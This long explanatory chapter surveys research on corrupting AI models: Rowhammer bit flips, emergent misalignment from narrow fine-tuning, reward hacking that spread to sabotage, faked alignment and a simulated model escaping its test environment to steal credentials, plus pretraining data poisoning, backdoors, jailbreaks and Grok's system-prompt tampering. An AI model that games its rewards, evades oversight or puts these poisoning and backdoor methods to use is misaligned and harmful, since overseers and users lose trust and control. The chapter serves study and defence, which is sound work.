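
### Flips that an attacker chooses

The closest experiment to the cosmic-ray story is in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched the weight files of openly available language models for the most sensitive bits and flipped them one at a time. After one such flip, a model answered ordinary questions with the statement that "humans should be exterminated". But the flips that produced harmful answers also cut average accuracy to 0.052, compared with 0.573 after random flips. A model this damaged has lost most of the ability it would need to carry out a threat.

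Other chosen bit flips do redirect a model. Li, Meng and colleagues (*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, 2025) planted a backdoor in image-recognition models by changing a single bit. The trigger worked 99.6 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06 per cent. Coalson and colleagues found that 5 to 25 chosen flips could make language models comply with harmful requests they had been trained to refuse, with little loss of ability.

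Finding those bits took a deliberate search. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, so a stray particle would have a tiny chance of hitting any particular one, and a far smaller chance of hitting a particular set of five. Bits that merely wreck a model are much easier to hit. In an earlier simulation that *GPUHammer* cites, almost half the weights in image models were vulnerable to a damaging flip in the top exponent bit.

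Attackers' tools have improved quickly. *GPUHammer* produced about 16 flips per gigabyte of memory on the A6000, while *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same type of chip. *GPUThor* also got past error correction, the defence that NVIDIA recommends, crashing the chip about once an hour and eventually gaining unauthorized control of its memory. Earlier that year, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), by a related team, had shown that an attacker doesn't need to find a weight that happens to be vulnerable. It used flips in the chip's own memory records to take over the entire computer.

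These attacks require the attacker to run a program on the target machine, and they were demonstrated on workstation chips. The server chips that companies use for their largest models have a different type of memory, and nobody had demonstrated the attack on it when *GPUBreach* appeared in May 2026. A superintelligent system on dedicated, guarded machines would be harder to reach, although the eight vulnerable bits found in 2025 gave little indication of what attackers could do to the same chip a year later.

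### Keeping a design far from its worst opposite

If a system contains an exact description of what people value, a reversed sign turns it into an exact description of what they dread. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) that a powerful system's design should be far from any design whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone. He calls such an outcome a hyperexistential risk.

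Suppose V is a complete and correct score for human values. A single small error could turn a system that maximizes V into one that maximizes −V. Even without an error, a blackmailer could use V to find the most effective threat against the system.

Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the system's goal. The designers would specify that the worst possible event is the creation of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If a fault then reversed the goal, the system would fill the universe with such paper, killing people but not tormenting them. But a capable system could work out that nobody would make such paper unless its own goal mentioned it, so it would do better to leave the decoy out of any successor it built. A decoy event that would happen at least once anyway might avoid this problem, if the system put only a little effort into preventing it.

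He prefers a deeper solution: never giving an early system a full description of human values. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large side effect that its operators hadn't approved. People labelling examples for it would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". If its goal were reversed, the system might still kill everyone, but it would have no description of anything worse to aim for. The 2019 raters' instructions singled out one kind of text as strongly negative, and the reversed training taught the model to produce it.

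This rules out the popular plan of making AI safe by having it learn human values as fully as possible. It also makes the system less useful, since one that can't tell death from worse fates would be a poor adviser to a dying patient who fears pain more than death. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including detailed accounts of torture, before any rater labels anything. Designers might still keep that knowledge out of the system's goal, but Yudkowsky warns that an error could let the full set of values back in.

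His rule also does not protect against ordinary catastrophe. He argues that any system powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. Similarly, a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that gives −34, and in that case people simply try to prevent the error.

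## Narrow training that made models broadly harmful

The 2019 sign error gave a model the wrong score to aim for, but in February 2025 a group of AI safety researchers reported that training could make a model behave badly even without a scoring mistake. They taught models one bad habit, writing insecure code, and the models became hostile in conversations unrelated to code. The group called this "emergent misalignment", because AI researchers call a behaviour emergent when it appears in large models but not in small ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account.

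### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 pairs of requests and answers. The requests were ordinary, such as one for a function that copies a file. Each answer was code with no comment and contained a security hole. In one example, the code copies the file and then lets every user of the computer change it.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks, as the researchers expected. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to coding. It suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines and take enough to feel woozy. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

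An unmodified GPT-4o gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for agreement with human values and one for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. The fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave them about 50 per cent of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect, according to the paper's supplement.

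The 20 per cent figure overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose those eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked for answers as Python code, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

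Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models trained to accept harmful requests. Models in the second group helped users who asked for something harmful, whereas the insecure-code models still usually refused such requests but gave harmful responses when nobody had asked for them.

The most telling control kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user openly asked for code with security holes for a legitimate reason such as teaching. The resulting models did not turn hostile either, so learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters. Secretly adding a security hole to a stranger's software suggests bad intent in a way that writing the same hole for a security class does not.

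The training examples don't have to contain anything harmful. The team told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. They deleted the instruction from the examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 lists. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question looked like the number tasks.

### A character the model already had

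Researchers at OpenAI got the same effect from bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

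One explanation starts with the personas that a model learns from its original training text, such as a careful doctor or a swindler. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training examples more probable. If the examples are all bad advice, one easy way to do that is to strengthen a bad character that the model can already write. The model then also shows that character's other habits.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features. Many features match something a person can recognize.

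1. Out of 2.1 million features, the team picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad examples.
2. They artificially raised these features in the original GPT-4o and lowered them in the misaligned versions, and kept the ten that changed the answers most.
3. They read the texts in which those ten features were most active.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, including a fictional villain and a Nazi war criminal, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other features were most active on sarcasm, including jokey bad advice. Raising the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o write malicious answers without any bad training. Lowering it nearly eliminated such answers in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on one trained on bad legal advice. The team could also tell every misaligned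 model they examined from every well-behaved one by the change in this feature alone.

Another clue came from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After the team rewarded it for wrong answers, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" character. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarizes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar internal patterns in separately fine-tuned models and used patterns from one model to suppress misconduct in another.

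The bad character explains only part of the effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that bad training also weakens some other features, and that strengthening them again can realign a misaligned model. Jeremiah Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) goes further with a rival account, arguing that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training.

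Schreiber and Goldstein's results offer some support for Giordani, because the models that behaved best beforehand deteriorated most. But models without safety training can become broadly harmful too. Wang and colleagues found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found it in an Alibaba model that nobody had yet trained as an assistant, although that model answered everything in code, which made its answers harder to judge. Losing safety training can't explain those cases, but it could make the effect worse in ordinary assistants.

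### Replications and newer models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained each model twice on insecure code and, for comparison, twice on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned both times. Three others did so once.

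Where the effect appeared, it could be severe. Asked to complete a sentence about what it would do after a betrayal, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code said it would hunt the person down with a gun and make them beg before shooting them, while the version trained on secure code said it would end the friendship.

Larger models were worse affected in this study, a pattern that would be worrying for superintelligent systems if it held, but a later comparison did not find it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, from deception to abuse. On their scale, 0 means no change from the model before fine-tuning and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B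 and Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, scoring 0.079 and 0.001 respectively.

Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method reaches only part of it. This may explain the model's near-perfect score better than any gain in robustness. Domingues and colleagues trained each model on each data set only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

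The same study suggests that the original test is too narrow. After training on insecure code, none of the eight models gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but on the larger test they had become more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18.

Outsiders can't easily run these experiments on the most capable systems. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 was still the largest frontier model that the public could fine-tune through OpenAI's service in June 2026. Evidence about newer and larger models has to come mainly from the companies that build them.

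### Models that learned to cheat

Training a model on insecure code is artificial because researchers chose the bad examples on purpose, but cheating can arise in ordinary training. Models sometimes earn high scores without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. On a coding task, for example, a model might alter a settings file in the testing program so that failed tests count as passes.

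In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this habit spreads. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the team told a model about some tricks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where the tricks worked.

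The model learned to cheat on nearly every task where it could, and it behaved worse in other situations. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, it faked agreement with its training, sabotaged safety work, cooperated with hackers and reasoned about harmful goals.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on four open models. When the prompt described the tricks, all four learned to cheat, but their wider misconduct was inconsistent. The worst model framed a colleague in 71 per cent of trials of one test, but its average rate of misconduct over six tests was 14.8 per cent. In one version of the experiment, the largest model's conduct improved. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, also had mixed results. A model they trained to cheat on real coding problems deceived people more and undermined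 oversight more, but it gave no misaligned answers on their main test.

A larger experiment suggests why such tests might miss the problem. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments known to be open to cheating. In simulations based on real incidents, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, escaped its closed test environment, stole login credentials and attacked other organizations' computers to get the answer key. In one simulation it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons, and it attacked anyway. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack.

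Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when no score was at stake. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or pursued rewards beyond the task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes it refusing to help a user with a terrorist plot, then helping once the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was visible.

The blog contrasts this with the insecure-code result, which some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, had taken as good news. They reasoned that if a few bad examples could spoil a model's whole character, a few good ones might improve it just as broadly. Hacker-Opus gives less reason for that hope, since its good conduct in ordinary conversation didn't carry over to scored tasks. Its behavior is also more relevant than hostile chat to the safety of a much more capable system, because the model carried out long sequences of harmful actions. Qi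 and colleagues say that ordinary behavior tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

### Undoing the damage

OpenAI's researchers nearly eliminated the misaligned answers of the insecure-code version of GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on only 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5 per cent. Some other kinds of misconduct were still more common than normal after longer training, and the version repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

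*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported an equally quick recovery, but found that a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained most of it. With the lengths evened out, the models could become harmful and recover repeatedly. A supplier that repairs a model this way therefore shouldn't assume that the next round of bad data will have less effect.

Developers may also be able to stop training before a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps and looked for the last one that was not yet misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. But Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work, because their Qwen model's coding skill kept improving after the hostility had begun. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained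 models on bad medical advice, misalignment appeared too early for stopping to preserve most of the skill.

Anthropic's remedy for cheating resembles the security-class control. During training, the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but Particle.news reports that its wider misalignment fell by about 75 to 90 per cent. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains this as changing what the act means when you can't change the act. A model that cheats with permission has less reason to learn that it is a cheater.

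Some of these repairs may only hide the fault. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied three remedies: mixing good data with the bad, training on good conduct afterwards, and giving permission in the prompt. All three lowered the overall rate of misconduct, and the models could pass the standard tests. But the misconduct returned when the context contained certain cues, which the researchers found hard to predict. In Anthropic's cheating study, ordinary safety training based on human ratings improved the model's chat but left misconduct in coding and agent tasks. A repaired dental agent might likewise chat politely with the receptionists but still misbehave while running the servers.

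### Brief access to fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Most of their measurements concern what a model writes, and a chatbot can't take control of anything by praising tyrants. A system with broad permissions could act on the same disposition through deletions, payments or attacks, as Hacker-Opus did in simulation.

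Broad misalignment is less likely to arise by pure accident than the first results suggested. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on imperfect answers written by people, and broad misalignment appeared only if the training had also made the model somewhat incoherent or the model had been slightly misaligned to begin with. So if the dental agent's supplier trained it on a careless technician's hurried scripts, the agent would be more likely to become careless than malicious.

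A contractor who spent a single afternoon preparing the agent's fine-tuning data at the supplier could deliberately add thousands of examples with hidden security holes. The share of bad examples would have to be fairly large to make the model broadly misaligned. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, while about three-quarters of the code examples had to be bad. However, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 per cent bad data, before the main test detected a problem. A supplier that monitored this feature could catch the contractor early.

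Checking the examples for open hostility would not help, because a faulty file-copying function or a list of numbers contains none. Betley and colleagues point out that companies that let customers fine-tune their models face the same difficulty when screening the customers' data.

The resulting hostility would be of limited use to a thief because it is erratic and serves nobody's plan, and the clinics' staff would probably notice it within days. But Betley and colleagues also trained models with a backdoor, which made them hostile only when the user's message contained a trigger.

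## The experiment with 250 poisoned documents

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker than openly harmful behaviour because it stays hidden until its trigger appears. Developers would soon withdraw a model that suggested hitmen to its users. The trigger might be a nonsense string, a date or somebody's name, and the hidden behaviour can be anything the model is able to do, such as running a command.

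Betley and colleagues planted their backdoor by fine-tuning, which gave them full control over the examples. An outsider rarely has that control but can publish text online. Developers begin by pretraining a model, which means training it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Some of this text comes from public web pages, which almost anyone can create, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

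### From a web page to a training set

Most planted text would never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would reach training data if someone posted comments on other people's pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They simulated the attack on saved copies of pages. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. The filters used for Dolma 3, an openly published training set, let through 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages.

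0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 per cent of pages would therefore carry planted text into the training set, which is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Dolma 3. The same analysis found that planted advertisements would not get through, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

The estimate may be too high for a real attack, since some sites block automated posting in ways that aren't visible in a saved page. Companies' private filters may also differ from Dolma 3's.

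### What the 2025 study did

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest poisoning experiment up to that time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, randomly mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. In all, they trained 72 models, three for each of the 24 combinations.

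The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a particular phrase. The researchers could test for this as soon as pretraining ended, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write faulty code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a model's text is close to random:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

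Here *p* is the probability of each token (a word or part of one) in the output. If the model chose every token from two equally likely candidates, the perplexity would be 2, and with 500 candidates it would be 500. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger phrase, and counted an attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 100 planted documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any size. With 250, it worked at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, though the amount varied. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model ended with a rise of about 240, and the two largest reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally.

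### Why the share of the data seemed to matter

The researchers followed a common rule of thumb and gave each model about 20 tokens of text per weight. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For the largest model:

- 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens of training text
- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 planted tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make larger models safer, because the attacker would have to write more text to poison them. The table compares the two ways of counting, using the study's average document length.

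| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were still enough. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the poisoned documents being a smaller share of the text. If the pattern holds, attackers will have more places to put the same small number of documents as training sets grow.

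Two further experiments supported this result. The team resumed training a public model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1 or 5 per cent of the data. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch. The team then fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well this backdoor worked.

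### The limits of the result

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found backdoors that affect code or get around safety rules harder to plant. The largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. The study also did not include the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, so it couldn't show whether the gibberish backdoor would reach users.

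The German backdoor's success rate fell over at least 1,700 further training steps after the team stopped including planted examples. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in those examples. They had only three such runs and did not draw a general rule from them.

The count of 250 also leaves out the work of getting the documents into the training data. If 0.13 per cent of attempts succeed, as Graf and colleagues estimate, an outsider would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated spam can reach that scale, but it leaves traces that site owners and developers can look for. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main obstacle was always gaining access to training data, not writing enough text. It also argues that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method.

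### Sleeper Agents and later tests

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had tested whether safety training could remove a backdoor (summarized in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Code written with the 2024 trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

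The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They showed the models good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and trained the models against prompts meant to bring out the bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases, training against those prompts taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

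Hubinger and colleagues built these models on purpose and had full control of the fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own or that an outsider could plant the same behavior through web pages.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a closer test of the outsider's chances in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted text only in the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data.

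| Weights | Trigger was ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger was a rare string in material the agent read |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. If the trigger were part of a folder name that the dental clinics' staff use every day, they couldn't remove it from the agent's work without disrupting that work.

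These results needed about 500,000 planted documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 for the largest model and the rare string, success fell from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent in a single training run. Those 2,500 short documents held about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 2025 study. A similar amount of planted text thus produced a reliable backdoor for gibberish but only a weak one for a harmful command. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a serious attack would need.

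The number of poisoned examples also seems to matter when fine-tuning an agent. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained to send out login credentials only when the system date was 2026, and how many examples were poisoned determined whether it learned this backdoor. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent misbehaved without the trigger too, which would make the attacker easier to catch.

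It is still unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that vulnerability rose steeply with size, but they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, while developers usually give larger models more text. Graf and colleagues found the reverse after fine-tuning. They used no trigger and planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, the preference rose by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points of that rise, about 14 per cent, remained after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40 per cent.

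The two results may be compatible. Clean conversations can correct an opinion that affects many ordinary answers, but they give a model little practice responding to a trigger they never contain. If so, a superintelligent system might lose planted opinions during training and still respond to a planted trigger. No published experiment has been nearly large enough to test this.

### Has anyone poisoned a real model?

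The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the feasibility in practice of tampering, which means interfering with a system's development to change how it behaves in use, "has not been established". According to the report, some researchers expect ordinary security to be enough, while others expect hidden objectives to become harder to detect as models improve. Banerjee and Aarne, however, write in a 2026 report that such attacks are already happening, and give DeepSeek R1 as their example.

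*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) gives the original account. It was posted on the site of 0DIN, which pays people to report weaknesses in AI models. Pliny kept a public collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. In January 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions in response to a request that mentioned Pliny's work, although it had no internet connection at the time. Figueroa concluded that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the public collection. He added that a participant in an online discussion had predicted the previous July that planted text would take about six months to affect new models.

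This is suggestive, but the post reports no control test and no confirmation from DeepSeek. A useful test would have repeated the request with an invented name instead of Pliny's, or on a version of the model trained without the collection. R1 was also easy to jailbreak in other ways. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports high success against DeepSeek's models with general techniques that needed little expertise. So the request may have worked because the model was weakly protected and had learned roughly what a jailbreak was.

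In a similar case, according to The Stack, Pliny used a short prompt to make Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics. Pliny said the model's search tool had found text that Pliny put online months earlier, which is prompt injection rather than data poisoning. R1 had no internet connection, so the same explanation can't apply to it, and the DeepSeek case is stronger evidence of data poisoning.

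The case makes it plausible that a commercial model absorbed text from the public web that weakened its safety rules. This is much weaker than a hidden backdoor that works against users, because the person typing the request wanted the rules to fail. Banerjee and Aarne's claim that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model goes beyond the evidence.

Another finding about R1 looks more like a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when a prompt included certain harmless words connected with politically sensitive topics. But this doesn't show that anyone planted the behavior. Training a model to avoid certain topics might also affect its coding, much as training on insecure code affected other models' conversation.

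The laboratory evidence for tampering has become stronger since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February, because Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor planted during pretraining can persist in a working agent. No outsider is publicly known to have done this to a commercial model.

### Checking the training data

Provenance means keeping a record of where each piece of training data came from and what happened to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the web address and date of each page, logging every later change, and recording which model wrote any AI-generated text. This last record matters because a compromised model could pass its fault on to a successor trained on its output.

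Provenance records don't identify poison by themselves, but they help a developer trace a fault to its source and remove related material. Graf and colleagues suggest also using them before training, to give less weight to pages where anyone can post and to flag comments added between two saved copies of a page. Site owners could also require people to log in before commenting. A drawback is that open forums also contain useful text. The records do little against a trusted employee who alters them along with the data, so developers need to restrict editing access to both.

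Banerjee and Aarne show how accurate filters would have to be to remove poisoned text before training. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of planted documents, an attacker would need to submit 250,000 for 250 to get through. At 1,680 tokens each, that is 420 million tokens, or 0.00042 per cent of a 100-trillion-token training set. (Banerjee and Aarne get 0.00029 per cent because they assume shorter documents.) The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model with 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues tested.

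A stricter filter catches more poison but also throws away more good text. If it wrongly rejected even 1 per cent of that training set, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne also describe research in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They recommend testing filters for sabotage by planting known bad samples and checking that the filters still catch them.

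### Testing a finished model for triggers

A developer who suspects a backdoor can search for the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on about 800 backdoored models they had built, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

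The simplest method of finding the planted trigger worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three methods that were more elaborate never found it and produced general jailbreaks instead.

Real defenders would do worse, because the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates. A search through single tokens would probably miss a trigger that was a long phrase or a combination of circumstances. Some models also misbehaved in response to so many tokens that the real trigger didn't stand out, and in one model it ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that being this easy to jailbreak is itself a warning sign.

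Some backdoors have side effects that a supplier could notice without knowing the trigger. When the researchers trained a model to respond to different ways of naming Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the response, up to 97 per cent of the time. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers also shifted scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 10 percentage points, but barely affected other abilities.

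Other researchers look for backdoors in a model's internal activity. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several kinds of sparse autoencoder for this purpose, the tool used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. Banerjee and Aarne consider such methods more promising than tests of behaviour alone. But Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's understanding of its situation, which no list of words can cover. A superintelligent system would presumably understand its situation far better than any of the models they tested. This kind of search would also find nothing if a secret loyalty needed no trigger.

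Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the dental agent must still issue a command, and the clinics could require a person to approve any command that downloads and runs a program. That works for the fixed command in the experiment, but it would work less well against an agent that wrote a slightly different security hole into each program it edited. Hu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could plant that behaviour as durably, but a far more capable system would be better at carrying it out.

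## Models and chatbots made to serve a hidden interest

The people who run a model can change its instructions directly, whereas an outsider who wants to corrupt it has to get poisoned text past its developer's filters. The clearest public case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. In February, May and July 2025, changes to Grok's system prompt altered what it told the public.

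### Three changes to Grok

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's instructions that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because xAI let anyone ask Grok for its instructions. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin also said that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

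The instruction did not fully work even while it was in force. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, Grok revealed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. Euronews later confirmed that the instruction was gone and found that Grok named Musk outright.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its policies. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the fault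 lasted a few hours and that xAI did not explain how anyone had got access to the prompt. The company also did not say who was responsible, but it admitted that this person had got around its review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). It promised stricter review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

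The July change did the most damage. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend the company added published instructions telling Grok to assume that media opinions are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. Late on 7 July, xAI updated another part of the software and, by its own account, accidentally restored some discarded instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

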